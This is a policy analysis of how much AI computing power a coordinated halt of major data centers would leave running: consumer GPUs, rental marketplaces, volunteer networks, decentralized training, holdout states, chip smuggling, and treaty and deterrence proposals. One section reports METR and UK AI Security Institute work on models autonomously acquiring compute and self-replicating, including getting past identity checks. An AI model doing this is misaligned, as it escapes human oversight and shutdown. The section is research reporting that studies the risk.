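The middle estimate equals the world's stock of specialized AI chips at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts that stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January, and Epoch AI's Nvidia figures exclude gaming cards. In theory, then, shutting down every AI data center might leave about half of that month's computing power in people's homes and offices.

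Adding up the memory of separate gaming cards greatly overstates what people could do with them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory on one device, while the memory of ten typical gaming cards is split among ten. Chips in a server can exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second, but a home connection of 100 megabits a second carries only about 0.0125 gigabytes a second. Some networks do split a large model among houses, but they have to send data across the internet several times to produce each token. Training a new frontier model this way would be much harder still.

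Most owners also bought their cards to play games and have no interest in running AI models. They leave the cards off for much of the day and might object to the noise and the electricity bill. If one card in a hundred were available at any time, the 39 million cards with 16 gigabytes would supply about 60,000 H100-equivalents. That would be a tiny share of the earlier total, but still enough to give hundreds of thousands of people their own model.

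However, the conversion understates how well a gaming card can handle a single conversation. An RTX 5090 has more than half an H100's memory bandwidth, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one such card could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. One owner could also buy many cards. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that inspectors checking how anyone was using a few dozen AI chips would also have to make sure that nobody had secretly assembled 100 high-end gaming cards, which are consumer products.

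## Small clouds, rental marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks

Someone who wants to run a large open-weight model can rent the hardware by the hour from many companies and individuals. If a coordinated halt covered only the hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest clouds, smaller suppliers could keep operating. How easily an authority could stop them depends mostly on what intermediaries there are between the customer and the chip.

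A small group can afford to rent the hardware needed to run large models. Cruz's *Orion-100B* gives mid-2026 prices of $1.25 an hour for an A100, an older Nvidia data center chip, and about $50 an hour for a server with eight newer B200s. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model without quantization, and renting one costs $30 a day. Eight B200s have about 1,400 gigabytes, more than twice what the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5 needs at 4 bits, and would cost about $1,200 a day.

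### Renting a machine

Specialist GPU clouds rent out AI chips in their data centers to other companies. CoreWeave, one of the largest, told investors that it had more than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024 and about 590 megawatts of power in use in September 2025. Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of its revenue in 2024, so much of its capacity serves firms that own the biggest clouds. Other specialists, such as Lambda, also rent single machines to anyone with a payment card.

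A customer opens an account, pays, and gets remote access to a machine in the cloud company's building. The customer then downloads the weights from a hub, starts the software that runs the model and sends it requests over the internet. The cloud company can suspend the account and shut down the machine within minutes. But it normally doesn't see which model a customer is running, so it could obey an order to stop everything much more easily than an order to stop one banned model.

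A marketplace adds another party, the machine's owner. On Vast.ai, owners range from data center firms to hobbyists with spare gaming cards. An owner installs the marketplace's software and sets a price. When a customer rents the machine, the software opens an isolated workspace on it for the customer's programs. RunPod, which claimed 500,000 developers as users in January 2026, has rented out both professional data centers' machines and privately owned ones. If either company closed, its rentals would soon end, but the owners would still have working machines and could list them elsewhere.

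Akash has no company acting as intermediary. A customer publishes a description of the job on a blockchain, machine owners bid for it, and the customer accepts a bid. The payment sits in a blockchain account and goes to the owner gradually as the job runs. The people who maintain the blockchain have no direct control over the owner's machine, so even if they halted the whole system, the job would probably continue until the owner noticed that the payments had stopped.

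These marketplaces are small. Vast.ai has advertised more than 10,000 GPUs, and Akash seems to have had around a thousand or fewer in 2025. Even 20,000 H100s would be only about 0.13% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, and many of the GPUs these marketplaces offer are much weaker than H100s.

Networks of phones have more machines, but each one can do much less. Comben reports in *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?* that Acurast, which pays people for the use of their phones, has enrolled more than 335,000 of them. About 40,000 are fully active on an average day. Acurast's co-founder claims that the active phones match about 2,340 high-end servers, but that comparison is of little use for large language models, which need far more memory than a phone has. Acurast's phones also do other work, such as collecting data from websites.

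### Splitting a model among volunteers

Petals, a free program that academic researchers released in 2022, lets volunteers run a model too large for any one of their computers. As with the six linked desktops described earlier, each computer stores some of the model's layers and passes its result to the next. The last one sends its result to the user's computer, which picks the next token and starts the process again. If a volunteer leaves, the user's program finds another machine with the same layers.

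Nobody pays or registers to use the public network. Its developers could close the addresses through which newcomers find it, but anyone can start a private network with the same software.

| Where the job runs | Who can stop it | How quickly | Usual identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist cloud | The company, its landlord or its power supplier | Minutes | Payment card, or a contract for large orders |
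| Vast.ai or RunPod | The marketplace or the machine's owner | Minutes | Email address and a payment |
| Akash | The machine's owner | Minutes, once someone has found and persuaded the owner | Cryptocurrency wallet |
| Petals | Each volunteer, for one part of the model | Seconds, but another volunteer may take over | None |

In the developers' best-known test, 14 servers in Europe and North America, with a mix of gaming and professional graphics cards, ran the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM at about 0.8 tokens a second. A single A100 that had to keep fetching weights from the computer's ordinary memory managed at most 0.18. The developers later reported up to 6 tokens a second for the smaller Llama 2 70B. At the speeds of these distributed systems, a 1,000-token reply takes between about 3 and 20 minutes. Hosted models commonly generate one in 20 seconds or less, and an RTX 5090 running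 the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model could in theory take 8 seconds.

Volunteers with faster chips would help only a little, because much of the time goes on waiting for messages. The model can't start on a new token until the previous one has passed through every machine, so:

*Time per token = number of machines × (delay between machines + calculation time on each)*

With 14 machines and a delay of 50 milliseconds between them, messages alone take 0.7 seconds per token. That limits the network to 1.4 tokens a second, even if the chips work instantly. More bandwidth would hardly help, because BLOOM passes only 14,336 numbers, about 29 kilobytes, from one machine to the next, and an ordinary 100-megabit connection sends that in just over 2 milliseconds.

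Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, put the delay in large training clusters at a few microseconds, compared with tens to hundreds of milliseconds over the internet. Engineers can remove only part of this difference, because light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A message from New York to London therefore takes at least 28 milliseconds.

A network can reduce the number of trips by using fewer machines with more memory, or by using a small model to predict several tokens ahead. It can also process many requests at once, which increases its total output without making any single reply faster. The method therefore suits large jobs where nobody is waiting for an answer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of SYNTHETIC-2, a project in which the company Prime Intellect split models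 among scattered machines to generate training data. Newer programs, such as Gradient's Parallax, choose routes between machines more carefully than Petals did but face the same delay.

For most people with a gaming graphics card, running a smaller model at home would be faster and more private than using a volunteer network. The network would be useful mainly to someone who needed one of the largest open-weight models after every suitable server had shut down.

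### Private servers open to the internet

No directory lists the machines on which people run models for themselves, but scanners can find some whose owners have left them open to the internet. Ollama, a popular free program for running models, accepts requests only from its own computer unless the owner changes one setting. *Silent Brothers* (SentinelLABS, January 2026), a study by researchers from the security company SentinelOne and from Censys, which maps the internet, recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 publicly reachable Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. A little over 30 percent of the servers were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026), with other large groups in the United States, Germany, France and South Korea.

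The total covers every server seen at any time during the study, so far fewer were running on a given day. More than a third appeared only once. A core of 23,000 servers produced nearly 76 percent of the observations, and about 5,000 of the most capable were online 87 percent of the time on average. In 2025 Cisco's Talos team had found only about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers through Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, and about a fifth of them had a model ready to use. The totals probably differ so much mainly because one team searched briefly and the other searched for most of a year.

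Neither survey shows how many people run models privately. Both missed Ollama users who keep the default setting, which hides them, and people who use different software. But a long study may count some computers more than once, because home internet addresses can change.

A halt of the largest data centers would reach the 32 percent of servers that SentinelLABS found on the hyperscalers' own machines, so its conclusion that no centralized action could turn this layer off is too strong for them. Another 32 percent were on telecom and home networks, where often no provider has the power to disable a server. The researchers could not classify 16 percent. An authority could use the same kind of scan to compile a list of addresses, but it would still have to find out who was behind each one.

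Most of the servers ran modest models, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72 percent of the stored versions used 4-bit quantization. Nearly half of the servers were set up to let the model use tools, for example to run code. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three leading families throughout, so even people who chose their models independently depended on the same few developers.

### Training on scattered machines

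People can keep using an existing model after a halt, but to improve it or build a better one, they would have to train a model. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, points out that rules based on computing power assume large, expensive clusters that are hard to hide. Training on scattered machines could weaken that assumption. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that link their own data centers from communities that train over the internet. A halt that closed the large data centers would stop the companies, but not necessarily the communities.

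Training needs much more communication than inference, because machines working on copies of the same model have to share corrections to all its weights. Epoch AI assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second. At that speed, sharing one full set of corrections for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 8 days, and training it in the usual way would take 5,000 years.

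Researchers have reduced this problem in two main ways. They let each machine train separately for many steps before it shares anything, and send only the largest corrections, stored in very few bits. Covenant-72B, which its developers called the largest run of this kind when they announced it in March 2026, used both methods. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corrections were compressed more than 146-fold. Participants trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time.

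The finished model has 72 billion parameters, and the participants trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1 percent on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, compared with 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says that people would have enjoyed using the model in 2023 or 2024, but that it seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

Anyone with at least eight B200s, the server that costs about $50 an hour to rent, could join the Covenant run. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, about 17 at a time. The Pluralis-8B run of July 2026 was much closer to training at home. Avraham and colleagues report that 330 machines, most with consumer GPUs, took part over 40 days and achieved 63 percent of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s. Like Petals, their system gives each machine only part of the model, so nobody needs enough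 memory for all of it.

Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, used a similar method to train Orion-100B, which has more parameters than Covenant-72B but was trained on only a thousandth as much text. Training ran on 48 rented A100s for about two days. By a common rule of thumb, a model of that size needs at least 2 trillion training tokens, which would have taken about seven years at the run's speed of 9,000 tokens a second.

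The table estimates each run's computing at six operations per parameter for each token. It compares the results with Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025.

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.01% |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 0.1% |
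| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | 0.0001% |
| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.005% |

The largest run therefore used about a thousandth of the computing used to train a frontier model that was already eight months old. Newer frontier models probably took more, so the share would be even smaller compared with them.

However, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years. To judge whether this was possible, Epoch AI looked at two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Bitcoin mining machines are worth about $30 billion,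 and the same money spent on AI chips could pay for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations.

From these examples, Epoch AI estimated that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but thought they were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. The Bitcoin figure seems the less useful of the two, because Bitcoin automatically pays miners for work that anyone can easily check, and it is much harder to check whether a stranger has trained a model honestly. Adding participants also wastes some of their work. Epoch AI roughly extrapolated that a run split among 10,000 groups would need six times as much computing as a centralized one to produce an equally good model.

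If a halt stopped the frontier from advancing, 20-fold annual growth would close a thousandfold gap in a little over two years. But that growth has depended partly on rented data center chips, which an effective halt would remove.

Today's networks also depend on central services that an authority could close. Covenant's participants exchanged their corrections through storage at Cloudflare, a large American internet company. New machines could join the Pluralis run only through a single program that the company operated. Machines left that run 607 times in 40 days, so it would have steadily shrunk without new arrivals. Other people could reproduce these services elsewhere, but they would have to prepare in advance or accept an interruption.

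Barnett suggests limiting the memory of any cluster that inspectors don't monitor. This could block a run like Covenant's, in which each participant had to hold the whole model in memory, but would do little against one like Pluralis's, in which each held only a part. He also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though he expects that skilled operators might avoid detection.

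Improving an existing model is a more realistic use for scattered machines than training a new one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and further training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which is inference that machines can do separately. In 2025 Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 from an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that generated the attempts used four times as much computing power as those that adjusted the weights.

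### Rules on identifying customers

No general rule in the United States requires cloud companies to verify all their customers' identities. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American providers to check the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained certain powerful models, but the proposal doesn't appear to have become final. Sanctions law forbids business with listed people and companies, so many providers check customers' names against sanctions lists, but this doesn't establish that a customer gave their real name.

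The department issued a narrower rule in November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the department's earlier guidance had treated renting out computing power as a service outside export controls, because the customer receives no hardware, software or technology. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a license to deliver advanced chips if it knows they will be used to give customers from China and certain other countries remote access to a large amount of computing power. Suppliers must also ask foreign data centers whether they have such customers, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule was to take effect when it was published in the Federal Register, but it had not been published by November 18.

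A "large amount" means more than 12 million points on a US government measure of processing performance, in one data center or several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, while eight are enough to run Kimi K2.5. Even the Covenant run, which used up to 20 groups of eight B200s at a time, would have totaled about 5.8 million points, less than half the threshold. The rule may make it harder for a Chinese company to train a frontier model on rented chips, but it was not designed to identify who is renting a single server.

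Limits set by companies can be even looser. According to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, Nvidia told data center operators in November that 51 percent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, which leaves up to 49 percent for Chinese ones. In June two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced the Cloud Security Act. It would allow but not require cloud providers to tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

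Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency has required cloud companies and data centers to record customers' verified names, addresses and reasons for renting, and keep the records for at least five years. Chinese cloud companies require real-name registration. The EU's AI Act does not generally require companies to identify people who rent chips. A customer who wants to stay anonymous can therefore look for a provider in a country with weaker rules, or use a marketplace that accepts a cryptocurrency wallet as identification.

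### Models that might acquire computing power themselves

Identity checks could also matter if the customer is an AI model. In November 2024 METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, described how a model outside anyone's control might obtain money, rent computing power and run more copies of itself. Its researchers found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale once models were capable enough, and thought authorities would have trouble shutting down copies spread over many hidden clusters. They relied on rough estimates of money and hardware, and did not claim that any existing model could do this.

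The UK AI Security Institute later tested separate parts of the process in *RepliBench* (2025). The best model could often succeed in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but models still struggled to pass identity checks at cloud companies and to set up lasting copies. In December 2025 the Institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. The tests used simplified, controlled settings, so these rates do not measure how often a model would survive in the real world.

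Barnett rates the release of autonomous models as almost impossible to reverse. If such a model lost the machine it was running on, it could look for another. It might get around stricter identity checks with stolen documents or a person's help.

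## Countries that might not join a halt

A government can order cloud providers and data centers on its own territory to stop, but it can't order another state to do the same. A country that keeps its AI chips running during a coordinated halt is a holdout. Unlike hobbyists and small cloud providers, a holdout may have enough chips to train new models as well as run old ones.

### Where the chips are

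A government's control over a chip depends on both where the chip is and where its owner is based. Police can disconnect only machines in their own country, but a government can also order companies based there to switch off machines they own abroad.

According to Epoch AI, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind these figures, is based on a list of individual machines. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the list's Chinese figures as a minimum, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing.

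Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, based instead on customs records and domestic production data. It reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. China's share may look smaller only because the method changed. The other 18 percent is in the rest of the world. If that share applied to the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026, it would come to 2.7 million. Even if the United States and China both fully carried out a halt, it would miss these chips unless other governments joined or the owners obeyed American orders.

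Many owners of AI chips might obey an order to halt. The five hyperscalers, all American, held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that such companies fairly often build data centers abroad. The US government therefore has some influence over machines in Europe, Asia and the Gulf, but a host government could object to losing services that its hospitals and banks depend on, and it could seize the data centers. Most Chinese-owned chips are probably in China, although Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries.

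The Gulf states' largest sites were still plans in Epoch AI's 2025 list. They included a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 was to build and run with American partners, and up to 500 megawatts over five years for Humain in Saudi Arabia. Epoch AI could only guess from the planned power supply how much computing these sites would provide. In April 2026 it warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, during the war in Iran, could disrupt investment from the region. The 2025 list also included gigawatt-scale plans in France, India and South Korea, so the number of governments whose consent to a halt matters is likely to grow.

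Russia seems to have far less. Its best-documented AI machine, Yandex's Chervonenkis, had 1,592 A100 chips when it entered the Top500 list of supercomputers in 2021. Together these chips have about as much arithmetic power as 500 H100s, but with 80 gigabytes of memory each, they could hold 199 copies of Kimi K2.5, the trillion-parameter open-weight model. Sanctions since 2022 have given Russian buyers good reason to hide later purchases.

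Nobody outside the industry knows where most of the world's AI chips are. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* listed 86 locations with an estimated 44 percent of global computing power.

### Chips smuggled to China

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the rules on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power.

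Every smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the total at both points. For the first estimate, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing or went to China, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in the Chinese gray market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for chips that buyers imported without a dealer.

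| | Estimate from diverted chips | Estimate from resale in China |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Indictments and press investigations | Reporters' contacts with sellers |
| Most important guess | 25% of diversion came to light | 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller |
| Median, H100-equivalents | 530,000 | 700,000 |
| 90% range | 180,000 to 1.6 million | 230,000 to 2.3 million |

The evidence for the diversion estimate is narrow. Two cases supply nearly 90 percent of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in its database. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company. The prosecutors explicitly claim in the indictment that $510 million of the servers reached China, though other passages suggest that most of them did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centers in Malaysia. Bloomberg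 found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 went to China. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit trade, adds that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

The 25 percent detection rate is an informed guess, which Epoch AI based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The report gives the plausible range as 10 to 80 percent in its main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. Lowering the rate from 80 to 10 percent would multiply the estimate by eight. Epoch AI combined its two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which narrowed the range and raised the median. As a result, the combined figure is close to the resale estimate, even though the diversion estimate got more weight.

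Other estimates are similar but not really independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington research center, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about Chinese sellers. Trade statistics offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Errors in either country's records could account for some of the difference. Still, the evidence that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled seems strong, even if the median estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

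An inspector using manufacturers' sales records to list China's chips would miss the smuggled ones. Selling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese government has had little reason to track them. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Those customers could keep using the chips if the countries hosting them did not join the halt.

### Huawei's data center at Horinger

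One of the largest known Chinese AI data centers is in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that it has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips and that its computers use 170 megawatts. The estimated computing power is 7 percent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

Analysts used satellite images to count and measure the cooling equipment, worked out how much heat it could remove, and inferred how much electricity the computers used. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay before installation. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports their estimate as about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. As a check, the analysts compared their estimate of 286 megawatts for four buildings, three of which are running,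 with the electrical substation (304 megawatts) and the backup generators (230 megawatts).

These checks support the power estimate better than the chip count, because a building can have cooling for chips that never arrived. Epoch AI assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are full, a rate reported for the whole Horinger district. Official figures give another rough check. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that authorities put the district's AI computing at 146,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). An H100 performs about one petaflop at 16 bits, so on that basis Huawei would have a little over half of the district's capacity, which is plausible.

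China is building AI data centers faster than it can supply them with chips. The first 120 megawatts of the Galaxy campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, took less than a year to build, and Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* reports a plan for 800 megawatts by the end of 2027. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a one-gigawatt site in the same city, though DeepSeek has not confirmed it. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that even with smuggled memory equal to ten times China's own supply in 2028, Huawei would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

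If China refused to join a halt, a large amount of computing power would stay in use, but it would not quickly replace what the rest of the world had switched off. China could also get more from the chips it has. The internet company Tencent has estimated that Chinese computing centers use their GPUs less than 30 percent of the time on average, according to ABC Color.

### What one holdout could run

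Suppose a country outside the halt has 100,000 H100-equivalents, somewhat more than Huawei has at Horinger and less than 1 percent of the world total in January 2026. If one copy of Kimi K2.5 needs eight H100s, the country can run:

*100,000 ÷ 8 = 12,500 copies*

If each copy handled 32 conversations and wrote 30 tokens a second in each, the country could serve 400,000 conversations at once and produce about a trillion tokens a day. If a long programming task took a million tokens, that would be enough for about a million such tasks a day.

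The number of copies depends more on memory than on the arithmetic power that H100-equivalents measure. An Ascend 910C has 128 gigabytes, so five of them have as much memory as eight H100s. The 105,000 Ascend 910Cs at Horinger could hold about 21,000 copies, twice the number calculated from H100-equivalents, though each copy would run more slowly.

A large country that doesn't join a halt matters more for what it could train than for how many copies it could run. At the efficiency assumed earlier, 100,000 H100s working together would perform 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. They could match the estimated training compute of Grok 4, about 5 × 10^26 operations, in roughly 145 days. The country could also publish the new weights, which would raise the remaining AI capability everywhere.

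### Why a government might refuse

The reason Washington gives most openly for not pausing is the fear of losing to a rival. In September 2026, shortly before a visit by the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, President Trump said that whoever wins the AI race wins everything. Antena 3's *Cursa AI dintre China și SUA se dă în stepele Mongoliei*, which relays a BBC report, adds that the United States cites China's growing abilities as one reason not to pause, although AI safety was on the agenda for the visit. A year earlier, the administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

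A country that is ahead can reasonably worry that a rival would use a halt to catch up in secret, while the rival can reasonably see a halt as a way to keep it behind. The United States has 72 percent of recent computing power and China has about 10 percent, so a freeze on new chips would preserve the American lead. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times has dismissed American warnings about Chinese AI as part of a Cold War strategy to contain China. It was responding to those warnings, not to a proposed halt, but its response suggests how Beijing might react to one.

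Beijing has been friendlier to international institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. But it also wants to spread the technology. Xi has personally encouraged Chinese companies to make cheaper, open models that other countries can adapt. According to Antena 3, the government aims to bring AI into 90 percent of industry and society by 2030. In Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026), Chinese experts call AI an "international public good". Countries that could never afford to train a frontier model have some reason to agree, since a halt could deny them the benefits of a technology that richer countries had already used to get ahead.

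Governments would still distrust verification even if they all wanted to stop. The low and high ends of the smuggling estimate differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, 13 times the size of the imaginary holdout above. A government asked to switch off its own chips could reasonably doubt that its rivals had switched off all of theirs.

Military use makes inspection harder, because a state that runs AI for intelligence or weapons will not want foreigners to see what its chips are doing. Some of these systems are also small enough to run on a drone and guide it to its target. Russia showed little desire for rules in this area in December 2024, when it joined Belarus and North Korea in voting against a UN resolution on autonomous weapons that 166 countries supported.

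A halt would cost American AI companies far more in sales than companies in China, the main rival of the United States. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A Gulf state that has spent heavily on data centers would have less to lose in total but perhaps more in proportion to its plans, and it might gain customers if it kept its machines running while others stopped.

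A government may also believe that the danger is exaggerated. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. The losses from a halt would be immediate and certain, while the catastrophe it is meant to prevent has not happened and experts disagree about how likely it is. A government can hold this view in good faith, and better inspections would not change its mind. Only evidence about the danger might, so a serious accident could alter the politics more than any improvement in monitoring.

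### An agreement that allows small clusters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to limit AI training. Members would declare their larger groups of chips to an international authority, which would monitor training runs above a set size. Members would also use satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence methods to look for undeclared sites.

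The monitoring applies to any "covered chip cluster", meaning one with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second or work together over a network. The draft gives the memory of 16 H100s as 1,280 gigabytes. Two copies of Kimi K2.5 fit within that limit, so anyone could run them without an inspector knowing.

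This limit makes more sense for training models than for running them. Sixteen H100s would need more than two years to do even the computation used to train Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet described earlier. But many groups of 16 chips could secretly be used together. The draft forbids this because it counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, but an inspector would have to detect the link in network traffic or hear about it from an informant. Better algorithms would also let 16 chips accomplish more each year, so the authority might have to keep lowering the limit.

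The coalition's strongest peaceful tool against states that refuse to join would be cutting off their supply of chips, which depends on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. This would hurt a Gulf state or Russia badly over time. It would hurt China less, because China makes some of its own chips, and it would not affect chips already installed. The draft allows members, as a last resort, to disable the hardware of a state that is pursuing superintelligence, even if that state never signed.

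Using force against a country that refuses to join a halt could start a war. Supporters can answer that a credible threat may make an attack unnecessary, and that superintelligence would endanger that country's own people too. But this answer depends on the country sharing their view of the risk, and a country that refuses to join may not. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

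### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence that doesn't require a treaty. It is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to build AI that would give it decisive power, its rivals sabotage the project. They can start covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data center. Since every major power knows this, none has much reason to start such a project.

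To maintain MAIM, states would have to publicize their readiness to sabotage, so that a rival did not mistake a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a wider war. Hendrycks and his coauthors suggest improving cyberattacks so that states need not use missiles, and building data centers far from cities in case they do. They also propose inspections and joint off-switches to make MAIM more stable. They accept that deterrence would mean little to a rogue regime or extremist group with many AI chips, and want governments to keep chips away from both.

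*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM has an advantage over a race, because each side slows the other down instead of speeding up. But the paper also gives reasons to doubt that deterrence would last. More efficient algorithms and training spread over many sites may eventually make large data centers unnecessary, leaving no clear target. And if states protected their projects well against cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missiles, which would risk nuclear war.

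Barnett and Scher raise other doubts about deterrence. It requires clear limits that rivals can monitor, but the steps toward superintelligence may have no obvious boundary. The projects would also need security strong enough to keep the weights from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for rival states to see the work and sabotage it. Leaders might hesitate to attack a data center in peacetime, since past sabotage of this kind has usually happened during wars.

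MAIM seems better suited to stopping a very large training run than to stopping a country from using models that already exist. Damaging one site's power supply might delay a long training run for months. But the 12,500 copies in the example above could run on separate servers in hundreds of buildings, and losing one building would barely affect the others. A rival would also find it hard to justify bombing a country for running a model that anyone can download.

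## How much a shutdown of the major data centers would stop

If the five hyperscalers switched off all their AI chips, about 70% of the world's AI computing power would stop. But the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, would keep running because it belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). SpaceXAI has its own models, and Anthropic has agreed to rent part of the site. Some of the best models could therefore remain available even if most of the world's AI computing power stopped.

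Judging the effect of a shutdown requires three measures: the share of computing power that stops, the share of actual use that stops, and the ability of the best model still running. The evidence is reasonably good for computing power and poor for use. The ability of the best remaining model depends less on either share than on who holds the model weights.

### Counting the chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running by then, depending on whether the delay is two quarters or one. The 15 million used in earlier sections for January 2026 falls within that range. *Largest AI Data Center*, a later Epoch AI analysis, put the world total at 20.2 million on March 31, 2026.

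The total has probably almost doubled since then. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and if it has kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 39 million by early November 2026.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses chip makers' revenue and disclosures to estimate how many chips of each type they have sold. It converts each total to H100 equivalents by multiplying it by the number of 8-bit operations that chip can perform per second and dividing by the H100's figure. The estimates cover dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which make up the large majority of the world total. In most of the 90 percent ranges, the high end is about twice the low end. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon, which has disclosed less. The count includes chips that owners have since retired, though these are probably few compared with recent sales.

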